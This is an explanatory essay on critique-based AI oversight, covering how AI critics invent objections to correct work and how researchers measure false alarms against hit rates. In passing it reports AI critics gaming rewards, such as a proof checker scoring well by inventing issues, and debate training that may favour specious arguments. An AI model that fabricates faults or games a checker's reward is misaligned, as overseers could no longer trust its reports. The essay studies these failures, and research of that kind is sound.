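# Invented Objections to Correct Work in Critique-Based AI Oversight

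## Critique as a means of oversight, and what an invented objection is

Critique-based oversight is a way of supervising AI systems in which a critic reports faults in a piece of work and a judge reads the report before deciding what to do with the work. The critic and the judge may each be a person or an AI model. The work can be anything that has a standard to meet, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof or a summary of an article. An invented objection is a reported fault that does not exist in the work, and critics sometimes raise one when the work has nothing wrong with it. The term does not imply that the critic intends to deceive.

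A judge who believes an invented objection may reject good work. If the judge's decisions are also used in training, the model that produced the work gets a lower score for it.

### Why developers use critics

Part of the reason is the volume of code. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its announcement of an automated reviewer that it sells, that code output per Anthropic engineer grew 200% in a year and that customers said many proposed changes were skimmed rather than read closely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where AI agents produce more code than people can thoroughly review.

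More reviewers would help with the volume of work, but not with work too difficult for them to judge, which is the worry in AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If people cannot tell good work from bad, the method rewards whatever looks good to them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) treat this as a fundamental limit on RLHF and expect even seasoned experts to run into it. Their paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, introduced CriticGPT, OpenAI's bug-finding critic. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably set hard enough questions, confirm the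 reference answers or evaluate whole solutions.

Critics might help here because checking a fault that someone else has named can be easier than finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise short summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Marro and colleagues argue that confirming an entire 50-page proof is valid may be infeasible, while checking whether one disputed step follows from the last is often manageable. They call the evidence for a specific error a "witness". It might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines, and the judge can check it against a short excerpt of the work. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) bases a training method on the similar idea that a weak supervisor can usefully criticise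 an answer without being able to solve or judge the whole task.

For the argument to hold, Marro and colleagues require that the judge never uphold an invalid witness. Under that condition, an upheld witness proves the answer wrong, while the lack of one shows only that the critics who attacked the answer failed to refute it. If judges sometimes uphold invalid witnesses, a rejection no longer proves the answer wrong. The case for critics therefore depends on how easily a judge can recognise an invented objection, which varies a great deal. A judge can settle some claims about a program in seconds by running a test, but a vague charge that a proof "skips a step" may make the judge recheck the whole proof, which is the work the critic was meant to save.

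Critics can also fail to help. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early model made no significant difference. The team suspected that the critic could not spot the bugs because it had far less computation than had gone into finding the solutions.

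### From work to verdict

Saunders and colleagues break the process into separate tasks. A model answers a question, and a critic reads the question and the answer and writes a critique. A person or another run of the model decides whether the critique is valid and helpful, and a model may then use it to write a new answer. The critic has to write a critique even when the answer is perfect. Separate scores estimate whether the answer has any flaw and whether the critique is any good, so a user can skip the critique or discard it.

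Applications use the verdict differently. Some use it to decide whether to accept the work. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for solving olympiad mathematics problems in which a verifier writes a "bug report" on each proof. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row. Repeating the check makes it less likely that the system misses an error, but it also gives the verifier more chances to fault a correct proof. If a verifier wrongly faulted a sound proof one time in ten, independently on each run, the proof would fail at least one of the five checks about 41% of the time.

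The critique may instead go to an author who revises the work. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's automated reviewer, describes several AI agents that each look for a different class of problem in a proposed code change. A verification step then checks their findings against the code's actual behaviour to filter out false ones. Each remaining comment carries one of three tags: Important for a bug that the author should fix first, Nit for a minor issue, and Pre-existing for a bug that was there before the change. No comment blocks the change by default, so developers decide whether to accept it, although a team can write its own rule that acts on the number of Important findings.

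In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and the price of a false objection changes again. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks when they train a code-writing model, because there they want to catch as many mistakes as possible. For the reviewer that people actually use, they want each finding to maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

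where P is a probability and C a cost. Some made-up numbers show how it works. Say a real bug caught early saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes 20 more. A comment is then worth posting only if the chance that it is right exceeds 37.5%. A comment that is certainly true but saves nobody any time comes out at minus 10 minutes, which is why the team warns that correct remarks about style can have negative value.

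### Four comments on one correct function

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that takes a list of up to 100 whole numbers and returns True if any number occurs more than once, and False otherwise. An AI model writes this in Python:

```python
def has_duplicate(numbers):
    seen = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n in seen:
            return True
        seen.append(n)
    return False
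```

The function is correct. For each number it first checks the list of earlier numbers, and only then adds the new one to that list. A critic returns four comments:

- "The function adds each number to `seen` before checking it, so it returns True for any non-empty list."
- "Searching a list is slow. This is a critical performance flaw that makes the function unfit for use."
- "`seen` would be clearer as `seen_numbers`."
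- "The function fails to raise an error when the list is empty."

None of the four should change the verdict.

The claim about the order of the steps describes an invented bug. The check comes first, and anyone who runs the function on a list containing only the number 3 will get False.

The complaint about speed is an exaggerated objection, which presents a real but minor point as a serious fault. Python can look up a number faster in a set than in a list, and the gap widens as the list grows. But 100 numbers need at most 4,950 comparisons, a delay no user would notice. The complaint would have been right if the programmer had asked for code to handle lists of ten million numbers.

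Renaming the variable is a nitpick: true, perhaps, and irrelevant to whether the function works. The programmer can take the suggestion or leave it.

The comment about empty lists correctly says that the function returns False for an empty list, but the critic made up the requirement that it raise an error. False is the right answer because an empty list contains no repeated number. This too is an invented objection, but it is harder to catch. Running the code will only confirm what the critic observed, so the judge has to check the original request to see that nobody asked for an error.

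*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains instructions for reporting faults in mathematical solutions, and these instructions sort such cases well. The critic must point to something actually written in the solution and explain why it fails under the solution's own assumptions. The critic must also show that the failure defeats something the solution needs, and must leave out any gap that a competent grader could fill without a new idea. The invented bug does not meet these requirements because the code does not do what the critic claims. The objection about empty lists adds an assumption, and the remarks about speed and naming do not show a failure in anything the programmer asked for.

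Real critiques mix these kinds. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate separately whether a critique contained a nitpick and whether it contained a "fake problem". In one of their samples, a function that should open files only inside a safe folder, the critic correctly spots an insecure check on the file's location. It then warns that opening the file in read-only mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities", and the team acknowledges that the critic overstated the other issues. The kinds are also not always easy to tell apart. The olympiad pipeline separates critical errors from gaps in justification, but according to its description, a minor gap can sometimes pass for a concise argument.

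*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gives some idea of which kinds of invented objection are common. Jin and Chen collected 4,190 explanations that five AI models gave for rejecting correct code, and assigned each explanation one main reason. Code counted as correct if it was the reference solution in a standard programming benchmark. Nearly half of the explanations (48.2%) alleged faulty logic or missing steps, often without a testable counterexample, which weakens the hope that named faults are easy to check. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were only a small share.

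### Wrong verdicts and wrong reasons

An invented objection is part of the critique, and the judge may still test and dismiss it. If the judge instead rejects correct work, the result is a false alarm. The literature has no settled name for this error. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the "positive" case, so they call its rejection a false negative. Researchers who treat a detected fault as the positive case call the same error a false positive.

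A judge can also reject flawed work for a fault it does not have. If the function above added each number to `seen` before checking it, it would in fact return True for every non-empty list. A critic who objected only to its handling of empty lists would still reach the right verdict, but a programmer who followed the advice would end up with a function that raises an error on empty lists and still returns True for all others. Scoring that checks only the verdict would count this critique as a success. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes the training of an AI model to check proofs, reports this problem in its first method. The checker could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the issues. The paper's remedy is meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of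 proof checking, evaluates a checker's verdict and also compares the faults it names with expert annotations. But *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) observes that research on oversight has mostly studied whether judges reach the correct yes-or-no decision, and much less whether they find the true problem when they reject flawed work.

Finally, a critic can miss a real fault, which can lead the judge to accept flawed work. A critic that never reports anything will never invent an objection, but it is useless. An experiment therefore needs sound work to reveal false alarms and flawed work to reveal missed faults.

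### Where invented objections come from

The simplest source of invented objections is error. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single practical test, not further argument, revealed the mistake.

A critic may also invent objections because it was told to find problems. BMad's *Adversarial Review*, a guide to an AI-assisted method of software development, tells reviewers to look for problems and warns users that an AI given this instruction will find some whether or not they exist. The warning comes from practitioners, not from an experiment. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which had models name three specific flaws in their own answers, notes that a model may fill the quota with three points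 of style, and that counting verdicts cannot show whether it found real problems.

A system may also raise a false objection because doing so is rewarded. In debate, where two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge less able than they are, a debater gains by being persuasive. Recchia and colleagues argue that such training might favour answers that are easier to defend over more accurate ones, and that specious arguments could become more attractive as judges grow less certain on hard questions. Inventing objections for this reason counts as strategy even if nothing in the system resembles a plan, since the reward alone could produce the habit.

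The wording of an objection rarely reveals its source. *ConceptRM* (2026), in a survey of AI code review, notes that models often present fabricated issues in a persuasive and authoritative tone. The critic's explanation is not much better as evidence. Jin and Chen check explanations against verdicts because a model can answer "No" and then argue that the code is fine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which analyses AI overseers' stated reasons for rejecting work, cautions that these are self-reports. The cause is uncertain even in the OpenSSL case. The first false report looks like an error, but the agents were searching for defects, and the search itself may have prompted it. To separate the causes, a researcher has to keep the work the same, change a condition such as the demand for faults or the reward for finding them, and see whether the objection disappears.

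## How false objections are measured

A critic's false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items it rejects, and its hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items it rejects. To compute F, a researcher needs work that is known to be sound, which is hard to get.

Jin and Chen call it a false negative when a judge or critic faults correct work, as do *SLMJury* (2026, a test of small models as judges) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Several of the studies below call the same error a false positive.

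### Sound work alone

The simplest test gives the critic only correct work, so every rejection is a false alarm. If the critic rejects 20 of 100 correct programs, the false alarm rate, F, is 0.20. The researcher can also read the objections to see what kinds of faults the critic made up.

This test does not measure whether the critic can find real faults. Its estimates are also imprecise, because certifying sound work takes a lot of effort and the sets tend to be small. A critic that rejects none of 15 sound items could still have a true rate of false alarms of about 18%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

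### Pairs that differ in one fault

Adding flawed items also gives a hit rate, but if those items are longer or on harder topics, the critic may be reacting to these differences rather than to the flaws. To avoid this, the researcher pairs each sound item with a copy containing a small change that breaks it, and shows the critic the two versions on separate occasions.

*RPCBench* (2026) tests whether AI models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations. It includes 400 pairs of requests, one clean and one corrupted, that share the same context and differ only in the premise under test. Eleven models answered every request, giving 4,400 answers to clean requests and 4,400 to corrupted ones. The models wrongly criticised the request in 24 of the answers to clean requests (0.55%) and caught the fault in 2,176 of the answers to corrupted ones (49.45%).

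In 2,158 pairs the model criticised the corrupted request and left the clean one alone. By subtraction, it criticised both versions in 18 pairs, only the clean one in six, and neither in 2,218. Only the 18 look like indiscriminate suspicion that happened to be right about the corrupted version. The models missed about half the faults, which was their main weakness.

A low rate on this test does not carry over to code review or proof checking, where the critic is usually told to look for problems. Paired tests also cover only work that a small edit can break. An essay with a weak overall argument has no obvious minimal repair, so it is unlikely to be in a paired test set.

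### Planted faults

In many tests, someone inserts a fault into the work and records where it is, so the researcher can check whether the critic found that fault or rejected the work for some other reason. McAleese and colleagues, for instance, had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by a model.

A test set made only of flawed items cannot measure a critic's false-alarm rate, because it contains no sound items for the critic to reject. A critic that answers "flawed" every time will have a hit rate of 100% on such a set. *RPCBench* gives this as its reason for adding clean requests.

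Counting every objection other than the planted fault as invented can overstate the number of false objections, because the original work may have had real faults that nobody noticed. The planted fault can also make later steps wrong, and it is then unclear whether an objection to one of those steps is false. Even a perfect count would only describe how the critic behaves on flawed work. The critic may invent more objections when the work is correct, because it has no real fault to report.

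Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Recchia and colleagues caution that planted errors may differ from those made by deceptive models or by models trained in debate.

### Grading each claim

A critique's overall verdict doesn't show how many of its objections are false, because a reviewer can recommend accepting a paper and still make three false complaints about it. To count false objections, people or models have to judge every claim in the critique.

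*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false objections in AI reviews of scientific papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The AI reviewers read 15 clean copies of papers in each field, and a panel judged each problem the reviewers flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of flags that the panel found clearly false. Ambiguous flags are counted separately.

The denominator of this rate is the number of flags, which the reviewer controls. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the machine-learning papers instead of 131, and the number of false ones fell from 12 to 9. But the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0%, because the prompt had mostly removed general comments, which were rarely wrong. The new prompt therefore leaves authors with fewer false complaints to answer, but any single flag is more likely to be false. Both the count and the rate are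 worth reporting, along with the share of papers that received at least one false flag, since nine false flags could be spread across nine papers or all be on one.

Grading individual claims also shows which kinds of objections are most often false, which a count of accepted and rejected papers would not. Across the strongest systems, the panel judged 30% of the flags about mathematics false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues. Half of all false flags in both fields were about mathematics.

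The cost is a second layer of judgement, which can itself be wrong.

### Why logs from real use are not enough

Companies that run critics have large records of what the critics rejected, but these records alone don't give a false-alarm rate. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports on 522 sessions with a financial-analysis system whose AI critics can veto other agents' work and send it back. The work passed on the first attempt in 130 sessions. The paper counts the other 392 as containing an error, for an error rate of 75%. Retries prompted by the critics led to approved work in 351 of these sessions, and users rejected the result in the remaining 41.

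Suppose that in 100 of the 392 sessions the first version had been fine and the critic had invented a problem. The log would show the same rejection, retry and approval as it would for a real error, so the measured error rate and the number of errors credited to the critics would both be too high. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure false positives in production without knowing whether each rejected version was correct, and suggest using labelled test data in future.

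They also argue that retries correct the problem, since wrongly rejected work will move towards approval in later rounds. But approval only shows that the critic stopped objecting. In a side test with a known answer, the team asked a single model that had reconciled some invoices correctly to verify its result, and the model switched to a wrong answer in three of five trials. The test was tiny and had no separate critic, but it shows that another round of checking does not always lead to the correct answer.

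User complaints can reveal faults that the critics missed, but they don't reveal false objections, because a user who never sees the first draft can't report that it was fine.

### Telling better judgement from readier rejection

Once a study has both H and F, it can separate two things that accuracy mixes up. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, treats each item as giving the critic some impression of how faulty it is. Flawed items give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The critic rejects everything above a cutoff. In the standard model both groups follow normal curves of equal width, and two formulas describe the critic:

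d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, so z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those centres. It is negative when the critic rejects work readily and positive when the critic needs a lot of evidence to reject it.

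A critic with H = 0.90 and F = 0.20 has z(H) = 1.28 and z(F) = −0.84, so d' is about 2.12 and c is about −0.22. Telling the critic to be stricter might raise the rates to H = 0.97 and F = 0.40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Criterion, c | −0.22 | −0.81 |
| Accuracy, half the items flawed | 85% | 78.5% |

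The critic has moved its cutoff, so it catches more flaws but raises many more false alarms. It is no better at telling sound work from flawed. It would seem more able if judged only by its hit rate, and less able if judged only by its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* applies the same formulas to AI overseers whose instructions stay fixed while the explanations attached to the work change.

The stricter setting catches seven more of every 100 flawed items but also rejects 20 more of every 100 sound ones. In a set with equal numbers of each, it is better only if a missed flaw does at least 2.9 times as much harm as a false alarm.

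The formulas can also be used to compare critics with very different thresholds for objecting. Pooling all eleven models in *RPCBench* gives a d' of about 2.5 and a c of about 1.3. By this rough calculation, the models separated good requests from bad ones somewhat better than the critic in the table, but they missed half the faults because their threshold for objecting was so high. Pooling models with different cutoffs can distort d', so the figure is only an illustration.

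If a critic catches every flawed item, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Beyond Accuracy* handles this with a standard fix, the log-linear correction, which adds half a rejection to the count and one item to the total before dividing, so 95 rejections out of 95 become 95.5 out of 96. With small samples, the correction itself can change d' noticeably. If the curves have unequal widths, a change of cutoff alone will also change d'. And since the formulas use only verdicts, they don't measure whether the critic's reasons were right.

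### When faults are rare

F is the chance that the critic rejects sound work. A developer whose work has just been rejected wants to know the critic's precision instead, which is the chance that a rejection is right. Precision depends on how common faults are.

Suppose a critic rejects 90% of flawed items (H = 0.90) and 20% of sound ones (F = 0.20), and it checks 1,000 items, of which 5% are flawed. It rejects 45 of the 50 flawed items and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 235 rejections, or 19%, are right. If half the items had been flawed, the same critic would have rejected 450 flawed items and 100 sound ones, and 82% of its rejections would have been right.

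Tests often use roughly equal numbers of sound and flawed items. This makes statistical sense, but it overstates how precise a critic will be on work that is mostly sound. In the 5% case, F would have to fall below 4.8% for even half of the rejections to be right. The stricter critic in the table would do worse than the original, with about 11% of its rejections right.

The mix of correct and flawed items also affects what share of a critic's errors are false alarms. *SLMJury* reports that for its three best judges, 60–65% of errors were acceptances of wrong answers. That percentage would change with the proportion of correct solutions in the test, so it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. For the critic with H = 0.90 and F = 0.20, false alarms are two-thirds of all errors when half the items are flawed, and 97% when one in 20 is.

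### ProcessBench and its combined score

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the standard tests of how well critics find errors in mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The critic reads a solution divided into numbered steps and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if all the steps are correct. It reports only the earliest error because whether later steps are correct is often debatable. For example, if a solution wrongly concludes that x = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not lead to the right answer.

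The researchers compute accuracy separately for flawed and correct solutions, which a study of false alarms requires. The critic succeeds on a flawed solution only if it names the right step, so accuracy on flawed solutions is stricter than a hit rate. Using it as the hit rate in the formula for d' would understate the critic's sensitivity.

Their headline score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

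F1 = 2 × A(flawed) × A(correct) / [A(flawed) + A(correct)]

The harmonic mean, or F1, is low whenever either accuracy is low, so a critic cannot score well by always objecting or always approving. But F1 weights the two accuracies equally and does not show which one is low. On problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level questions, GPT-4o scored 51.4, and a model that Zheng and colleagues had trained on people's ratings of single steps scored 50.7. Despite the similar scores, GPT-4o wrongly faulted correct work about three times as often. It was right about 58.4% of the correct solutions, and the trained model about 87.3%. GPT-4o located more of the real errors, 45.8% against 35.7%.

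Two weaker models had more extreme results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted only 1.5% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 99.1% of them but located almost none of the errors. Their F1 scores were 2.8 and 4.1, respectively.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports the combined score for a new method of training step-by-step checkers. The score is an acceptable summary if the two accuracies appear beside it.

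### When "sound" work has real faults

All these measures depend on the label "sound" being right. If a critic finds a real fault that the people who built the test missed, the test will count it as a false alarm.

As a shortcut, researchers in mathematics usually label a solution correct if its final answer matches the reference. Zheng and colleagues had experts read the reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources. A critic that objected to half of those Omni-MATH solutions might therefore have raised no false objections.

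More recent models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested several models on 32 questions and found this in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because whenever a baseline model had answered these questions correctly, its reasoning was unsound. The paper calls a correct answer with unsound reasoning a false positive, which is a third meaning of the term.

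Expert labels are better but still fallible. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) re-examined proofs that were marked correct in a dataset but rejected by AI verifiers. It sorted the verifiers' objections into critical errors, minor errors and nonsense. Many smaller models rejected large numbers of proofs without good reason, but for GPT-5 mini and stronger models, most of the apparent false alarms pointed to critical errors that the annotators had missed. Similarly, CriticGPT found errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

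Bad labels distort the scores of good critics the most, and can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 1,000 items labelled sound, of which 100 are actually flawed. A strong critic that rejects 5% of the truly sound items and 90% of the flawed ones will have 135 apparent false alarms. A weak critic that rejects 10% of the sound items and 30% of the flawed ones will have only 120. The weak critic appears more trustworthy on sound work, even though its true false-alarm rate is twice as high.

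The obvious way to check a program is to run tests. A failed test proves that something is wrong, provided the test matches the task. Passing every test is weaker evidence that the program is correct, since the tests may not include an input that breaks it.

When no test can be run on a proposed answer, someone can solve the problem without seeing that answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) used this method on CritPt, a set of physics challenges whose official solutions are not public. Specialists checked the questions and worked out their own solutions. They found errors in 21 of the 56 challenges they reviewed, repaired 19 and dropped the other two. An answer is more reliable when two people reach it separately, because they are unlikely to make the same slip, though they may both misread the question in the same way.

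Having experts read the finished work is the most widely applicable remedy. *ProcessBench* had three experts examine each solution and, if they disagreed, added up to two more until three gave the same answer. It discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes disputed cases, where critics may be most likely to raise doubtful objections. The false-alarm rate on the remaining solutions could therefore understate the rate on ordinary work. The experts also had the reference solutions, which they needed on the hardest problems, so mistakes in those solutions could have influenced their judgments.

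Researchers can also have experts recheck items that a critic rejected, as the study of pessimistic verification did. This catches flawed work that was mislabelled "sound", where the critic's correct objection would otherwise count as false. But if the experts recheck only rejected items, mislabelled work that the critic approved keeps its "sound" label, which makes the critic look better than it is. Rechecking a random sample of approved items would show how large this effect is.

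### FindTheFlaws

FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, is the most varied collection built for this purpose. It covers mathematics, science, medicine, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Its parts differ in how their correct and flawed work was produced, which affects what each part can measure.

The mathematical part, Modified TheoremQA, starts from expert-written solutions. A GPT-4 model broke each one into steps, then produced a version with an error and stated where the error was. The researchers checked and corrected the results by hand and kept 95 questions. Each flawed solution is an edited copy of the correct one, so this part comes close to the paired design.

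GPQA Diamond Plus uses graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 again drafted a correct and a flawed solution to each, and specialists, most of them with doctorates, reviewed them. Of the correct solutions to the 191 questions that were kept, the specialists revised or rewrote 45 and found no problem with 143. For the other three, they confirmed only that the new version had added no errors to the original. The specialists tried to make the flawed solutions subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. Each flawed solution argues for a different answer, so most of its text differs from that of the correct solution.

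For programming, the team took correct human-written programs from a public collection and had GPT-4 insert bugs into others, keeping only the altered programs that failed the original tests. Two programmers then judged each program, and a computer science lecturer settled 32 cases in which they disagreed with each other or with the original label. Half of the 648 programs are correct and half are flawed, but the correct and flawed programs solve different problems. The team also chose the flawed programs because GPT-4 had missed their bugs. This lowers the hit rate for GPT-4, and perhaps for similar models, without a matching effect on false alarms, so a criterion computed from this set partly reflects this selection.

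The medical answers contain natural errors. GPT-4 answered 319 exam questions, most of them chosen because it got them wrong, and two clinicians evaluated each answer without seeing the official key. In 97 cases neither clinician chose the official answer, and the researchers set these aside as unreliable. The published version of the study by Recchia and colleagues lists the remaining 222 medical items as reliable, compared with 382 of 396 science solutions. The clinicians' expectations may also have affected the medical labels. After the researchers told them that the model did poorly on these questions, one clinician's rate of agreement with it fell from 69% to 58%. The other clinicians as a group showed no significant change.

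In law, surgery and Lojban, experts reviewed model-written arguments sentence by sentence. A sentence counts as correct only if no reviewer saw a problem. In surgery, the two reviewers disagreed on 479 of 2,383 sentences, which were excluded from the test.

Critics must label each solution correct or flawed and explain any error. A model then compares the explanation with an expert's. On the science questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on the combined score for verdicts, but GPT-4o identified the error the expert had found in 41% of flawed solutions and Claude in 65%. The comparison of explanations covers only flawed solutions. When a critic rejects a correct solution, the results record a false alarm but do not classify the objection.

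One programming task is to find the mistake in an argument that reaches the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Even human experts matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time. A low match rate may mean that an argument has several real problems, so a critic that names a different problem from the reference has not necessarily invented it.

*FindTheFlaws* also reports verdict scores as F1, but its F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with correct solutions as the positive class. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts, so the false-alarm rate is one minus recall. A critic that accepted every science solution would score 0.67 on this measure but zero on the F1 used in *ProcessBench*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 96% of the flawed solutions but scored only 0.53 because it rejected 62% of the correct ones.

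### Demanding a fault or allowing none

The critic must also be able to mark work as correct. *ProcessBench* provides −1 for this, and *FindTheFlaws* provides the label "correct". If the instructions instead require a fault, any critic that follows them will object to every item, including the correct ones. H and F are then both 1, and d' is zero however good the critic is. The separate scores that Saunders and colleagues used avoid this problem.

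The programming part of FindTheFlaws used both kinds of prompt. To collect arguments about each program, the researchers first asked GPT-4 whether the code solved the problem. If they still lacked an argument against a program, they told the model to "point out the bug", which presupposes one. If that failed too, they asked it to write as a potentially manipulative programmer who would argue persuasively for a bug even if the code had none.

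Demanding a bug produced invented objections to programs known to be correct. Recchia and colleagues mixed these with other arguments to test whether a model can recognise a false case against good code. The procedure does not show how much the demand increases false objections, because only programs that still lacked an argument against them got the leading prompt. Measuring that would require giving the same correct programs to the same model under both prompts.

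## People asked to find fault with sound work

When Recchia and colleagues told GPT-4 to report a bug, it did so even for correct programs. People may also invent faults when asked for a critique. This matters for AI oversight because people still rate outputs for training and judge what critics report. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements enter every stage of alignment training, but that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements.

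A clean test would have some people criticise sound work and others simply assess it. Two older studies partly approximate this. In one, psychologists resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. In the other, doctors examined children whom other doctors had already cleared. Neither is a clean test, because nobody had independently established that the papers were sound or the children healthy. Later experiments on perception are much better controlled, but they use coloured dots and faces instead of proofs and programs.

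### Published papers, submitted again

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took one research article by researchers in prestigious American departments from each of 12 respected psychology journals. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with fictitious ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each manuscript back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

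Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission, so nine of the articles went on to a full review. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, and the journals rejected eight of the nine articles. The stated grounds were often "serious methodological flaws".

If the articles were sound, the referees had invented or exaggerated those flaws, but journals also publish flawed work. In *Science fails us again (or, how consistent is the peer review process?)*, a blog post about the study, Blattman writes that he would not be surprised if the typical psychology paper had methodological flaws. The first referees may have missed real problems that the second ones caught, or both groups may have seen the same weakness and disagreed about how much it mattered. To find out, someone would have to check each objection against the article, as the panel in *Auditing AI peer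 reviewers* did for AI reviews.

The change of names creates another difficulty. These journals let referees see who had written a paper, and a reader of Blattman's post asked whether the first reviewers had known the authors. The first referees may have forgiven weaknesses in papers from famous departments, or the second ones may have searched harder because they had never heard of the Tri-Valley Center. The study was partly meant to test for such a "halo" effect, according to a summary of *Peer Review*, Ceci and Peters's 1982 magazine account of it. If the second referees did search harder and the papers were sound, their objections would still be false, but the cause would be the author's apparent status and not the request for a critique.

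The journals ordinarily rejected about 80% of submissions. If a journal rejected papers at random at that rate, it would reject at least eight out of nine about 44% of the time. The result is therefore close to what one would expect if the published articles had no advantage over other submissions. This suggests that peer review is inconsistent, but it does not show that the second referees were unusually harsh.

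Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on the study, gives another reason why good papers might fail. He reviewed the empirical research on scientific journals and drew from it a sardonic "author's formula" for getting published, in which authors should avoid important problems, surprising results, challenges to existing beliefs, simple methods, full disclosure and clear writing. If Armstrong is right, some papers do badly for reasons unrelated to mistakes. A paper that discloses everything in plain language may also give a referee more to attack. However, his formula concerns which papers journals accept, and does not establish that the referees' stated objections were false.

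### The tonsil study

In the mid-1930s the American Child Health Association studied 1,000 schoolchildren in New York City, about eleven years old. Surgeons had already removed the tonsils of 611 of them. Doctors examined the remaining 389 and recommended the operation for nearly half. The association then sent the children who had passed to other doctors, and sent those who passed again to a third group. The paediatrician Harry Bakwin publicised the results in 1945, and Universität Hamburg's *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen*, a teaching page based on his article, gives the counts:

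| Examination | Children examined | Surgery recommended | Share | Children who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 389 | 174 | 45% | 215 |
| Second | 215 | 99 | 46% | 116 |
| Third | 116 | 51 | 44% | 65 |

The share of children judged to need surgery hardly changed between rounds, although each new round excluded the children whom earlier doctors had considered the worst cases. If the doctors had applied a fixed standard with reasonable skill, the share would have fallen. Suppose that 40% of the 389 children had diseased tonsils, and that the doctors recommended surgery for 90% of those children and 15% of the healthy ones. They would still have recommended surgery for 45% of the children in the first round. But few of the remaining children would have been diseased, so the share would have dropped to about 20% in the second round and about 16% in the third.

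One explanation for the steady 45% is that the doctors compared each child with the others in the group. Some children in any group will have larger or redder tonsils than the rest, and a doctor who judges this way may recommend surgery for the worse half. According to the Hamburg page, the doctors did not know that earlier examinations had cleared these children.

Inconsistent judgement would produce the same totals as a relative standard. If every doctor had recommended surgery at random for 45% of the children, three rounds would have left 389 × 0.55³, or about 65 children, the number the association ended up with. Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel*, a news report on Bakwin's article, leans towards inconsistency, reporting that the association found "little rhyme or reason" in the doctors' decisions.

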